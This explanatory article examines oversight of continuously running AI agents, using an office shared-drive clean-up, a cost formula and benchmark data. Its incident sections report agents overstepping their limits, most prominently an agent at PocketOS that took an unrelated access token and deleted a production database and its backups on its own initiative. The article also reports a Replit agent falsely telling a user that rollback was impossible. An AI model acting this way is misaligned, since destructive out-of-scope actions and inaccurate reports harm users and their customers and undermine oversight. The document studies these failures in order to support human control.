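# Overseeing AI agents that act continuously: specifying intent and limiting the cost of ambiguous instructions

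## From single requests to continuous work

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching the web, editing a file, sending an email or running a program, and other software carries them out. A language model alone only produces text. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes an agent as a model working inside a control loop, with an interface, a record of its state and a set of permissions. The model infers a next step, calls a tool, receives the result and uses it to choose the following step. The surrounding software, which engineers call the harness, determines what information reaches the model, which tools it can call, when a person has to approve something and when the loop ends. Agents that use the same model can therefore behave quite differently if their harnesses differ.

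Most agents so far have worked by *episodic execution*, in which the agent acts on one request, returns the result and waits for the next. In *continuous execution*, the agent keeps acting without a fresh request for each action, either in one long run or on a schedule or trigger. Continuous work often relies on a *standing instruction*, which stays in force and authorises many later actions. "Send me the sales figures" is a single request, but adding "every Friday" makes it a standing instruction. The person who wrote it may forget the exact wording while it is still in force.

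Single requests and continuous work differ in degree. An agent that makes four tool calls in thirty seconds to answer one question also acts without a new request for each call, but few people would call it unattended. As a run gets longer, or a schedule keeps starting new runs, more of the agent's actions take effect before a person next checks its work.

### Long runs, scheduled runs and stored state

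People use "always-on" and "long-running" for several different arrangements. A programmer may ask an agent in the evening to convert a large body of code to a new format and read the result in the morning. This is one long run, with one request, perhaps hundreds of actions and a definite end. In another arrangement, a clock or an incoming message starts the agent again and again. Each run may last only two minutes, but nobody requests it individually, and the runs continue until someone cancels the arrangement. A third arrangement involves stored state, which is whatever carries over from one run to the next, such as a remembered preference, a list of unfinished tasks, a saved password or a permission. Stored state doesn't depend on how long a run lasts or what starts it. Even a chatbot that acts only when asked can remember a person's dietary restrictions for years.

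An agent's stored state can include conversation context, memory of past episodes, a resumable task record, a learned skill and durable authority. Zhu and Cai warn against treating these as interchangeable. Durable authority deserves the closest attention in oversight, because an agent may retain no record of what it deleted last night and still have permission to delete more tonight.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), the largest survey of the area, defines an always-on agent as one whose policy at time *t* (the rule by which it picks its actions) depends on state accumulated before *t*, beyond the current prompt or task. The agent must have an identity that survives restarts, maintain durable state of its own that it can change, and be able to use that state in later actions, since a record that it writes but never reads has no effect. The definition does not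 depend on running time. An agent that wakes once a day counts as always-on if what it stored yesterday shapes what it does today, while an agent that runs without pause but wipes its state between requests counts as episodic.

Whether an agent executes continuously is a separate question from whether it is always-on by that definition. The overnight code conversion is continuous because hundreds of actions follow from one request while the programmer sleeps, but by the survey's test it is episodic if the agent resets afterwards. An assistant that remembers its user but acts only when spoken to is always-on for Ding and colleagues, although its execution is episodic. A nightly clean-up that consults its own notes from earlier nights is both continuous and always-on. If the same clean-up starts blank each night, it is still continuous but harder to classify as always-on. Ding and colleagues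 count agents with stored triggers as always-on, yet a schedule that the agent neither owns nor can alter hardly meets their second condition.

Neither usage is wrong. Ding and colleagues want to know whether old records still have the authority to license new actions, and they found that research has focused more on accumulating such records than on governing or undoing them. Estimating the consequences of an unclear instruction requires knowing how many actions it will govern before anyone corrects it, and even an agent with no memory can take many. The survey partly separates these two concerns. It asks whether a scheduled or constantly running agent should act at all at a given moment, and whether what an agent stored in its last session still authorises what it is about to do when a person opens a new one.

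### An instruction for a shared drive

Suppose the office manager of a small design firm looks after a shared drive that is nearly full. She gives an agent access to the drive and types, "Each night, clear old files off the shared drive." She wants room for new projects without anyone losing a file they need. A colleague who had worked there for a year would know to leave the contracts alone, but the agent has only her instruction and whatever it can infer from the files to guide it.

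The sentence looks complete, and it leaves at least five things open:

| Open point | Readings that a sensible person might give it |
|---|---|
| "old" | Nobody has edited the file for a year; nobody has opened it for a year; the project has ended; a newer version exists |
| "clear" | Move the file to an archive; put it in the recycle bin; delete it for good |
| "the shared drive" | Every folder on it; only the manager's own department; also the folders that other teams have linked into it |
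| What is exempt | Nothing; contracts and tax records; templates; files that the firm's lawyers have asked everyone to keep |
| When to stop | When tonight's old files run out; when the drive has enough free space; when the manager cancels the job |

Some of these readings give different answers for the same file, which is easy to miss. A letter template that nobody has edited for three years but that staff open every morning is old by the date it was last edited, but not by the date it was last opened. Copying the whole drive to a new server may reset the dates on every file, in which case no file will count as old by those dates for another year.

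The manager's sentence has three faults. The first is ambiguity. An *ambiguous instruction* has two or more reasonable readings that lead to different actions. "Clear" is ambiguous because it can reasonably mean either "archive" or "delete", and wrongly archiving something is much easier to correct than wrongly deleting it.

An *underspecified instruction* leaves out information the task needs. The manager didn't say which folders were exempt. Reading her instruction more carefully won't reveal the list, because it is in her head or in the lawyers' correspondence, and nothing in the instruction refers to it.

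A *mis-specified instruction* is clear but asks for something other than what the person wants. Suppose the manager and the agent have settled everything in the table. "Old" means unopened for a year, "clear" means move to the archive, and the exempt folders are on a list. The agent follows these rules every night, but the drive stays full because video that the designers produced last month takes up most of the space. The manager wanted space but asked for the removal of old files, and on this drive a file's age is a poor guide to whether it is wasting space.

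The word "old" is both ambiguous about which date matters and underspecified about how many months must pass. The labels are still worth keeping apart because the repairs differ: someone has to resolve the ambiguity by choosing a reading and fix the underspecification by supplying the missing fact. Mis-specification is harder to catch because the wording gives no sign of it. The manager could reread her perfected instruction ten times and approve it each time, because she would have to look at the drive to find the mistake.

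The words "Each night" make all of this worse because files keep getting older. The agent may do no harm in January, when the only files that match are from projects that have ended, but by June the firm's template for annual reports has gone a year without being opened, so it matches too. The instruction also applies to files and folders created after the manager wrote it. Even if she had checked every file on the drive that first evening and found each one correctly sorted, she could still have been wrong about what the agent would do in the summer.

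### What the person sees, and when

Suppose the manager had left out "each night" and asked the agent, on a Monday, to clear old files off the shared drive. The agent does it and returns a list of what it moved. She reads at least the top half of the list because she wanted the job done and is curious how it went. She spots the letter templates, tells the agent to put them back, and words her next request more carefully.

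In episodic use, the person has to ask again for more work and usually reads the last result first. Nobody designed this as a safety measure, but it acts as a check. The check is weak because it happens after the first batch of files has already moved, people skim long lists, and if the agent took "clear" to mean permanent deletion, the manager learns about the templates too late to save them. But if she catches the misreading, it will have affected only one request's worth of actions.

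Designers have also relied on the single episode, for their own reasons. Ding and colleagues describe an episodic "contract" under which an agent resets after each task. Most of the reasoning about its safety then covers only one episode, and the agent is behaving well if the current prompt is clean and the current tool calls are authorised. Ding and colleagues' point concerns stored state, but the episodic pattern also happens to supply the manager's reading of the list, which no component of the agent provides.

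When an agent works in one long run, the manager reads the results only at the end, and by then the later steps may rest on an early mistake. An agent that spends the night reorganising the drive might clear the old files first, then rename the remaining folders, then update the links inside project documents to match the new names. If the first step went wrong, the manager finds out in the morning, after the agent has completed two more steps that build on it.

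A schedule can remove the occasion to check the agent's work, because the manager has no next request to bring her back to the results. The agent may well send a report each morning, and she may read it for the first week. After forty near-identical reports, reading another is a chore she has to choose to do. The first real sign of trouble may be a missing file, which is a poor warning because nobody notices until somebody needs it. That person may be a designer on another floor who has never heard of the nightly job and assumes a colleague moved the file.

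### Wiener's warning

People worried about machines running ahead of their supervisors before language models existed. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), published an essay in the journal *Science* titled "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation". Wiener granted that people may in principle come to understand anything their machines do, but he worried that they would understand it too late. People and machines work on different time scales, so human criticism can arrive long after it would have been useful, as when a driver sees a wall and brakes too late. Writers on AI safety still cite his conclusion that if we cannot effectively interfere with a machine once we have started it, we had better be sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really want.

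Wiener's argument rests mostly on speed, but one of his examples is quite slow. He imagines a bottle factory whose owner has programmed it for maximum output. The owner goes bankrupt, with a stock of bottles nobody will buy, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He could have stepped in on any day of those six months, but as far as he knew, he had no reason to.

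The nightly clean-up resembles the bottle factory much more than the car. The manager can cancel it at any time, so Wiener's condition that nobody can interfere does not strictly hold. In practice, she will not interfere with something she is not watching, so she relies on the purpose she typed on the first evening nearly as much as if she could not interfere. But because she can, some remedies are available that Wiener's stricter case would rule out, such as arranging for her to look at the right moments.

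### Agents on sale in late 2026

Agents that work this way are now consumer products. Meta launched its personal agent Muse in September 2026, with a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). The agent runs on a dedicated virtual machine in Meta's cloud, so it can work while the user's phone and laptop are off. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it keeps working after the user closes the app and comes back when something changes or when it needs approval. It asks before taking what Meta calls sensitive actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase. A second agent on the same machine, the Sentinel, has to approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Users can also open an audit trail of everything Muse has done and plans to do, though this only helps if they read it. Meta also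 advertises that Muse will act on details a person mentioned only once, which is convenient if the details are still correct. These are Meta's statements about its own product.

OpenAI sells "workspace agents" to businesses, and its examples include both kinds of repeated run. One agent pulls data every Friday, draws charts, writes a summary and shares the report with the team. Another monitors support channels, public forums and Slack, and turns the feedback into prioritised tickets. By default, these agents ask for approval before every action that changes something in a connected app. According to an OpenAI help page, customers can switch this setting to "Never ask" for some apps. An agent doing the nightly clean-up would then act on the manager's sentence and remove the files without anyone approving the removal.

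At the end of September, OpenAI added dots, personal agents that each have their own cloud computer and browser. TechRadar's *OpenAI launches Dots, its always-on AI agents that are always watching* reports that the user sets goals and boundaries, the dot works out the steps, and the user can see whether each activity is in progress, scheduled or completed. When a dot has no assigned task, it carries out "proactive research" through the user's connected apps. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* notes that in this mode the dot can only read, because OpenAI has barred it from sending messages, changing content in apps or controlling the browser on its own. That restriction is a sensible response to having no instruction, but it doesn't apply when the dot is acting on a bad one.

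In its safety advice for another product, ChatGPT agent, OpenAI tells users to avoid vague, open-ended prompts such as "Check my email and handle everything." The advice appears under data safety and privacy, where OpenAI's concern is that an agent with a broad task and broad access may expose private information. Even without attackers, the prompt would be a poor one for the same reasons as "clear old files."

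What these products can do is clearer than how much of the work of delegation they have taken over. *Avatar Intelligence* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a position paper in favour of such agents, reviews Muse, dots and two competitors, Grok Bot and Cue, and concludes that people still have to set the goals, decide how much authority the agent gets and approve the most important steps. In its example of a research task, the agent finds and summarises the documents, while the user still has to resolve unclear objectives, correct the agent's interpretations and judge whether the result is good enough. The paper argues this without measuring users' time. Its argument does fit the shared drive example, where the agent spares the manager evenings of sorting through folders but she still has to work out what she means by "old".

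## Estimating what an unclear instruction will cost

Before the agent's first night on the shared drive, the office manager can roughly estimate the damage her instruction could cause. It depends on how likely the agent is to misread her, how much work it does each night, how long the mistake goes unnoticed and whether anyone can still undo it by then. All values are illustrative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
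|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that the agent misreads the instruction | 0.2 |
| *m* | Wrong actions per night if it does | 20 files |
| *D* | Nights until someone notices | 1, 10 or 45 |
| *R* | Nights during which someone can still undo an action | 30 |
| *c_r* | Cost of a wrong action that someone can undo | $5 |
| *c_i* | Cost of a wrong action that nobody can undo | $200 |

Her sentence left five points open. If the agent has a 95% chance of settling each one as she intended, and the points are independent, it gets all five right about 77% of the time. That leaves a 23% chance of a misreading, slightly above the one-in-five estimate.

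If the agent wrongly removes a file that is still in the recycle bin, someone spends a few minutes finding and restoring it, which costs $5. Twenty such files a night cost $100. There is a one-in-five chance that the agent misread the instruction, so the expected loss is $20 for each night before someone notices.

Now suppose the recycle bin empties itself of anything older than 30 nights. When someone notices the mistake after *D* nights, the files from the latest 30 nights are still there and any earlier ones are gone. The nights therefore split into a cheap group, min(*D*, *R*), and an expensive group, max(0, *D* − *R*), which gives the full formula:

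expected loss = p · m · [c_r · min(D, R) + c_i · max(0, D − R)]

The expected loss is $20 if someone notices the mistake after one night and $200 if they notice after ten. If they notice after 45 nights, 30 nights at $5 and 15 nights at $200 add up to $3,150, and multiplying that by 0.2 × 20 gives an expected loss of $12,600. This is 63 times the ten-night loss, although the mistake ran only 4.5 times as long.

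The expected loss rises much faster after *R*. Each further night that nobody notices adds $20 up to the 30th night and $800 from the 31st. The agent still moves 20 files to the bin each night, but by then the oldest 20 also drop out of the bin each night, and nobody gets a warning.

A 30-day window is realistic, since InfoQ (2025) describes a deletion platform at Netflix that allows recovery for that long. A steady 20 files a night is less realistic, because a drive that nobody has cleared for years has a backlog, and the agent may take most of it on the first night. If it moved 500 wrong files to the bin that night, they would all leave it together, and their cost would rise from $2,500 to $100,000 at once.

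### Why a misreading doesn't average out

The manager will lose nothing if the agent understood her instruction correctly and $63,000 if it didn't. The $12,600 is an average across those two possibilities. If the errors were random slips, her losses would move closer to the average as the job ran longer, but with a misreading they won't.

Suppose an agent moves 200 files a night, and there is a 20% chance that it has misread its instruction in a way that makes 20 of them wrong every night. A second agent moves the same number and understands the instruction perfectly but is careless, so each file has an independent 2% chance of being wrong. After ten nights, both agents have an expected total of 40 wrong files. The careless one will nearly always produce between 28 and 52, while the other will produce either none or 200. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is about 16% of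 the expected total for the careless agent after ten nights and 7% after 45. For the agent that may have misread, it is 200% at both points. A firm can plan for carelessness because the total becomes more predictable as the work accumulates. It can't plan for a misreading in the same way, because every file depends on the same reading of the instruction.

An agent can also repeat a single mistake thousands of times within minutes. In September 2026 a developer told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to repair some software by working on copies and to leave the original files alone. As TechRadar's *I broke something* recounts, one test copy contained 614 Windows "junctions", which look like ordinary folders but point to another place on the disk, in this case the original files. While deleting the old copy, the agent followed the junctions and deleted about 55,550 files in less than two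 minutes, only about 7,300 of which should have been deleted. The story rests on one user's Reddit post, which has since disappeared. The instruction also seems to have been clear, so the agent misunderstood the disk rather than what the developer wanted. But a misread instruction would have repeated in the same way, and the success of ten other repair jobs did not reduce the damage.

Repetition does make a misreading easy to find if somebody looks. If 10% of the files are wrong and the manager checks 20 at random, she has an 88% chance of seeing at least one error (1 − 0.9^20). That error is also more useful to her than a random slip would be, because she can work out which rule the agent applied and correct it, which prevents the same error on later nights.

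Checking 20 files on the first morning reduces her expected loss over 45 nights from $12,600 to about $1,550. Nearly all of the remaining loss comes from the 12% chance that she sees nothing wrong and stops checking. Checking a second sample the next morning reduces the expected loss to about $210.

She has to choose the files at random, since the first 20 in the list may all come from one folder. She also has to recognise a wrong file when she sees it. If she would spot only half of them, her 88% chance of catching the error falls to 64%. A misreading that affects few files is easy to miss. If the agent mishandles only templates, and templates are 1% of the files it moves, checking 20 files will reveal the mistake just 18% of the time.

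### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms and keeps its data with a cloud company called Railway. The case is a useful test of the formula, partly because the formula doesn't fit it well.

According to the firm's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway. It searched for an access token, which works like a password for programs, found one in an unrelated file and sent Railway a single command. The command took nine seconds to delete the live database and the backups on the same volume.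 Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* dates the deletion to 24 April.

Crane says he alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so someone noticed the single wrong action almost at once. On the shared drive, one wrong file noticed after the first night has an expected cost of $1. At PocketOS, noticing quickly hardly helped, because *R* appeared to be zero. Railway's API, the interface through which programs send it commands, carried out deletions immediately and offered no undo, as Abdelwahab explained for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Someone who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it.

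Railway also kept off-site "disaster backups", and the data was restored. According to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the restoration took 30 minutes from the time the two were in contact. The 30 minutes can't have started with Crane's first alert, since he was still waiting for an answer more than 30 hours after the deletion. In the meantime, customers were arriving to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the Saturday helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

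The real loss was therefore between *c_r* and *c_i*. The action could be undone, but most of the damage came from the hours before anyone did so. The formula assigns a fixed loss to an action that is later reversed, which is reasonable for an old file in a recycle bin but wrong for a database that a business uses every minute. Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter in its handbook on running reliable services, treats lost data as lost access and recommends detecting problems proactively and repairing them quickly. PocketOS detected the problem within minutes but had to wait more than a day for the repair.

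#### Was there an unclear instruction?

Accounts differ on whether anyone told the agent to clean something up. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the agent misinterpreted a command to "clean up unused resources", which would make the case similar to the manager's nightly job. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes the agent as "misinterpreting a routine task" and doesn't mention a clean-up.

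The evidence better supports the version in which nobody asked for a deletion. Crane's post mentions no clean-up command and says the agent acted "entirely on its own initiative". Abdelwahab agrees that nobody told it to delete a database. Crane and Railway had good reasons to blame each other at the time, so their agreement on this point is some evidence that it is true. Business Today itself quotes the agent telling Crane "you never asked me to delete anything", but the press gave that quote too much weight. The agent wrote its "confession" afterwards, in reply to a question, and a language model can produce a plausible explanation of an action whether or not it is true.

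If Crane's version is right, the agent took an *out-of-scope action*, meaning one that the person did not authorise, whether or not it does harm. The task may still have been underspecified, for example about what to do when a login fails, but Crane's post doesn't give its wording. In the estimate, *p* covers only misreadings, so an overseer who wants the total risk has to add the chance that the agent understands the task but takes an out-of-scope action while trying to finish it.

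#### Credentials and backups

Unclear intent could at most explain why the agent tried to delete a volume. The attempt succeeded because of the token, which Crane had created to add and remove web domains but which turned out to work for everything else too. He says every Railway token has blanket permissions. Abdelwahab says Railway did offer tokens limited to one workspace or project, but concedes that the company didn't make the choice obvious. A token that worked only for domains would have made the command fail, whatever the agent believed about its task.

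The backup setup was a separate fault. Railway's documentation included the caveat "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." Crane's most recent surviving copy was three months old. If he had kept a recent copy elsewhere, he could have restored it that afternoon.

In the formula, the token determines how bad the worst available action is, and the location of the backups determines *R*. Neither depends on how well the task is worded. Better wording might have prevented this deletion, but it would have left the same token and backups in place for the next mistake.

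A week later, Railway announced in *Changelog #0288* (2026) that it had extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API. That would have been ample time for Crane, who noticed within minutes, but it would do little for the office manager, who may not hear about a missing file for six weeks.

### How long an action stays undoable

*R* can sometimes be looked up. According to Railway's instructions for one type of database, scheduled daily backups are kept for 6 days, weekly ones for a month and monthly ones for three months. But the figure can depend on how the agent carries out the action. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, another Railway customer lost a volume. In the support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explained that the 48-hour window in the documentation applied only to deletions through the website. Testing the undo button on the website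 would not have shown whether a deletion made the way an agent was likely to make it could be undone.

Backups can also fail without anyone noticing. In October 2026, an AI agent reportedly deleted the finished edit of a season of the Swedish version of the TV competition *The Challenge* weeks before broadcast. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, the backup system had failed and the producers had to re-edit the season from raw footage. The broadcaster, TV4, attributed the loss to "the human factor" and not to AI.

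An agent can also wrongly report that its mistake is irreversible. When an agent made by the software company Replit deleted entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's database, it told him that a rollback (returning the system to its earlier state) was impossible. Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin tried one anyway and got his data back. Trying to reverse a mistake is a more reliable test than asking the agent whether it can be reversed.

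Treating *R* as fixed is also a problem because one action can destroy both the data and the means of restoring it. The command at PocketOS deleted the backups on the volume along with the data. The agent that followed the Windows junctions also deleted the stored history that the developer could have used to recover his files. A copy that the agent can reach with its own permissions shouldn't count towards *R*. In November 2026, Claude deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes while renumbering pages. The professor recovered them only because Dropbox kept earlier versions out of Claude's reach, according to *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026).

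### When a vague instruction is good enough

Accidents like these make news, but they are a poor guide to ordinary delegation. Suppose the manager asks for "a short summary" of the firm's inbox every Friday. The agent may well misread "short" half the time. If the first summary runs to two pages, she asks for half a page from then on. The misreading takes her a minute to correct, which is probably less time than she would have spent defining "short" beforehand.

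Most of what agents do is more like the summary than the database, and Anthropic has estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions appear irreversible. If the same share of wrong actions were irreversible, a thousand of them at the shared drive's prices would include 992 reversible ones costing $4,960 in total and eight irreversible ones costing $1,600, an average of less than $7 each. This is a good argument for tolerating a lot of vagueness if $200 is a fair price for an irreversible action, but that price may be too low, since a single action at PocketOS stopped other people's businesses.

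Even on the shared drive, the manager can leave some of her sentence vague. If "clear" means "move to an archive on another disk and keep it there", *R* never runs out, and the expected cost of 45 unnoticed nights falls from $12,600 to $900 without any change to her definition of "old". If she instead halved the chance of a misreading by refining that definition, but let the agent delete files permanently after 30 nights, the expected cost would be $6,300. Spending an hour perfecting the definition of "old" is probably a waste if the files are going to an archive.

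### What the manager can measure

She can measure *R* by having the agent remove a dummy file through its usual route and then trying to get the file back. She can also time the attempt to get *c_r*, though she can't tell from one file how long it takes to restore nine hundred. She can find the number of files the agent moves each night in its log, and check a random sample to estimate roughly how many are wrong. She can't know *m* before the job starts unless the agent first lists the files it would move, without moving any.

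*D* is partly up to her. If she schedules 20 minutes every Monday to check a sample, she will probably catch a common error within a week. Otherwise she has to guess *D*, and using the average can mislead her badly. Suppose someone is equally likely to notice after one night or after 59. The average is 30 nights, for which the formula gives $600. But the true expected loss is $11,910, the average of $20 and $23,800, because the late case falls well past *R* and the early case saves too little to offset it, so she should work out the bad case separately.

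The cost of a permanent loss, *c_i*, is also mostly a guess. Many old files are worthless, but one signed contract may be worth more than everything else on the drive, so an average of $200 depends heavily on files she hasn't thought of. To estimate *p*, she could ask three colleagues what they would do with her sentence. If they disagree, the risk of a misreading is clearly not small, but she learns less if they agree, because the agent lacks their years of experience in the office.

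She often doesn't need a precise *p*. Suppose settling the meaning of her sentence would take half an hour of her time, worth $50. If a misreading would run for 45 nights and cost $63,000, the half hour is worth it as long as *p* is above 0.08%. Her guess of 20% could be two hundred times too high and she would still make the right choice. If she is sure to catch the mistake after one night, a misreading costs $100, and the half hour is worth it only if *p* is above 50%.

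## Writing the instruction: goal, limits and authority

The manager decides to spend half an hour rewriting her instruction, "Each night, clear old files off the shared drive." It might become the following, with illustrative folder names and numbers:

> The shared drive is nearly full. I want 500 GB free for new projects, and I don't want anyone to lose a file they need. If those two conflict, keeping files matters more. Each night, look through the Projects and Marketing folders, but not folders that other teams have linked into them. A file is old if nobody has opened or edited it for 12 months. Move old files to the Archive disk, keeping the same folder structure. Don't delete, rename or edit anything, and don't change who can open a file. Leave contracts, tax records, templates and everything on the list in Legal/Keep where they are. Our layout files load their images from the project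 folder, so a layout breaks if its images move without it. Move at most 200 files a night. Stop when 500 GB is free or no old files are left. It's fine to stop short of 500 GB, but if we are still short after a week, send me a list of what takes up the most space. If these rules don't clearly cover a file, leave it and add it to a list for me. If thousands of files have changed date at once, move nothing and tell me. This instruction ends on 31 March unless I renew it.

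### What each part is for

The old sentence described an activity but didn't define success. The new version starts with a result the agent can measure. If the drive is full of recent video, the agent will fall short of 500 GB, and after a week the manager will get a list with the video at the top.

The agent's inputs are the two folders, the dates on the files and the lawyers' list. Because she points to the list instead of copying it, the lawyers can update it without her, but she also depends on them to do so. Some file systems don't reliably record when someone last opened a file, so she should check that hers does before relying on those dates. The line about changed dates covers the case where somebody copies the drive to a new server and resets the dates.

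Replacing "clear" with "move old files to the Archive disk" makes mistakes reversible. The ban on deleting, renaming and editing is useful even though she has asked only for moving, because an agent that finds the Archive disk full may look for another way to reach 500 GB, such as deleting duplicates. The cap of 200 files stops the agent from moving the whole backlog on the first night, before she has looked at a sample.

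The sentence about layouts is background knowledge that a colleague would have but a stranger wouldn't. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that fixes a bug without understanding that the fix has to be backward compatible, meaning that it must keep working with older software. The manager could have written a rule about images instead, but the background fact is more useful because an agent that knows why images matter can apply the same reasoning to fonts.

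The exceptions add information that the old sentence left out. She names them by kind, so the agent has to recognise a signed contract even though the file may well be called "scan_0041.pdf". Because the agent may be unsure, she adds a rule for files the instruction doesn't clearly cover. Leaving such a file alone is a good default here because it only uses disk space. It would be a bad default for an agent that renews the firm's web addresses, because the firm can lose an address if the agent does nothing.

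She also tells the agent that it may stop short of the target. *ScopeBench* (2026), a set of security tests, examines what happens when an agent can't reach its goal within its limits. In one task, the agent may try to read a restricted helpdesk ticket from its own account but may not reassign the ticket to gain access. The attempt fails, and the correct response is to end the session without the answer. An agent that believes it must succeed has a reason to reassign the ticket. Permission to fall short should weaken that reason, although it can't remove it.

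The end date protects her against omissions she doesn't know about. If she had forgotten to exempt templates, the instruction would have lapsed in March, before the annual-report template would have counted as old in June.

There is some evidence that these are the right things to write down. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 44 documented cases in which an agent went beyond what its user had authorised. Drawing on these cases and earlier research, it lists pressures that lead agents to do this, five of which come from the user's instructions or settings.

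| Trouble in the instruction | What the new version does about it |
|---|---|
| Its extent or stopping point is unclear | Names two folders, a nightly cap and a target |
| A phrase has two workable readings | Replaces "clear" with "move to the Archive disk" |
| An expired directive still seems to apply | Sets an end date |
| Goals conflict and nobody has ranked them | Puts keeping files above freeing space |
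| A standing setting conflicts with a current instruction | Nothing yet |

The last row could still cause a problem if she once turned on a setting that lets the agent remove duplicates automatically. That setting would contradict her ban on deleting, and the agent would have to guess which one she means. She should either switch the old setting off or add a line that gives her new instruction priority.

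### What the purpose adds

The new instruction opens with the kind of statement that US Army doctrine calls the *commander's intent*, a short account of an operation's purpose and the situation the commander wants at the end. Subordinates use it to act sensibly when the plan no longer fits and they can't get new orders. For example, a commander might want a platoon to guard a bridge to keep the enemy from crossing the river. If the platoon knows only that it must guard the bridge, it will stay there even if the enemy starts wading across a mile upstream.

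Suppose that in February the designers start saving 3D models, a kind of file the manager never thought about, and that new models reuse parts from old ones. The old models meet her definition of files ready for the archive. An agent that knows she doesn't want anyone to lose a file they need has reason to leave the old models where they are and add them to her list.

The military comparison is imperfect because officers share years of training with their commander, and separate rules limit what they may do in pursuit of the intent. An agent might treat a stated purpose as permission to do anything that achieves it, such as emptying everyone's recycle bin because the manager wants space. The agent at PocketOS was also pursuing a sensible goal when it deleted the live database.

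She can guard against this by letting the agent use the purpose as a reason to leave a file alone, but never as a reason to move a file her rules don't cover. Her draft implies this by telling the agent to leave uncovered files, and one more sentence would make it explicit. The restriction makes the agent less flexible. If it finds 400 GB of duplicate video that her rules don't cover, it may report the video but must leave it alone, even if she would have been delighted to have it dealt with. That tradeoff seems worthwhile for a job that runs at night with nobody watching.

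### Why the list is never finished

In "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" (2018), the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield compare instructing a machine with writing a contract. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what each party should do in every circumstance. Practically all contracts are incomplete. People can't foresee everything, writing terms for unlikely events costs more than it saves, and some terms would be useless because no court could check whether anyone had kept them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that designers face the same difficulties when specifying an AI system's goal.

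Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If there is a vase in its path, the robot has no reason to go round it, because the reward doesn't depend on vases. A human worker would go round, although his employment contract doesn't mention vases either. They explain that law and custom fill the gaps in his contract. He knows what other people would expect of him and what would happen if he said that nobody had told him to avoid the vase. They conclude that researchers should try to build AI that can fill gaps in its goal from the same sources, since no amount of care in specifying the goal will close them all.

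They were writing before language models could run office errands, and the vase is now less of a problem. A current model was trained on a great deal of text about offices and can probably infer that a firm wants to keep its contracts. It can't infer that this firm reuses one template each spring or that its layouts break when images move, because no law or custom contains those facts. This suggests that the manager should spend her half hour describing what is peculiar to her office and leave out much of what any competent stranger would know.

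Economists who study incomplete contracts also ask who has the right to decide when the contract gives no answer. Her rule for uncovered files reserves that right for her. The rule works only if the agent recognises when its instruction doesn't cover a file.

### When nobody has stated the limit

Zhang and colleagues used AuthorizationBench, a benchmark they published in October 2026, to test how well agents stay within limits they have to infer. Each task has an "authorization contract" that consists of the instruction, the completion criteria and the actions that are out of scope. The agent sees only the instruction, and the graders use the rest. In one task, the user asks the agent to find out why a program won't compile and lets it consult an online forum. The agent completes the task by reporting the correct fix, but it acts out of scope because it first uses the user's account to post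 a reply that contains sensitive code.

The researchers turned each of the 44 documented cases into a task and created another 242 tasks by changing the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent, for 286 in all. They ran every task with four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, which gave 24 configurations and 6,864 trajectories. They designed the tasks so that the out-of-scope action was technically possible but the agent could always finish without it. A simulated user answered the agent's questions but volunteered nothing.

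The agents acted out of scope in 19.2% of trajectories. The best configuration did so in 10.5% and the worst in 26.6%.

Agents took an out-of-scope action in 19.1% of the 6,327 trajectories where they completed the task, practically the same share as overall. A manager who checks in the morning only that the drive has more room would therefore miss the problem. More reasoning didn't help on average, as the rate was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. The effect varied by model, though, with GPT-5.6 Sol improving from 17.0% to 13.9% and Claude Sonnet 5 getting worse, from 16.2% to 19.6%.

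The researchers also compared 87 pairs of tasks that differed in the kind of pressure on the agent. In one version of each pair, someone had planted malicious text, such as a forged approval. In the other, the pressure was ordinary, such as an inconvenient official procedure with a shortcut beside it, or an urgent-looking item just outside the task. Agents went out of scope in 17.6% of the malicious versions and 23.5% of the ordinary ones. One plausible reason is that developers train models to distrust planted commands, but a convenient shortcut doesn't look like an attack.

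The result most relevant to a nightly job comes from a smaller test in which each configuration attempted 30 tasks three times. In 24.3% of these sets of three attempts, the agent acted out of scope at least once. If each attempt had carried an independent risk of 19.2%, the figure would have been about 47%. It therefore seems that agents tend to overstep repeatedly on some tasks and not at all on others. Three attempts are few, but the pattern resembles a misreading that doesn't average out over many nights.

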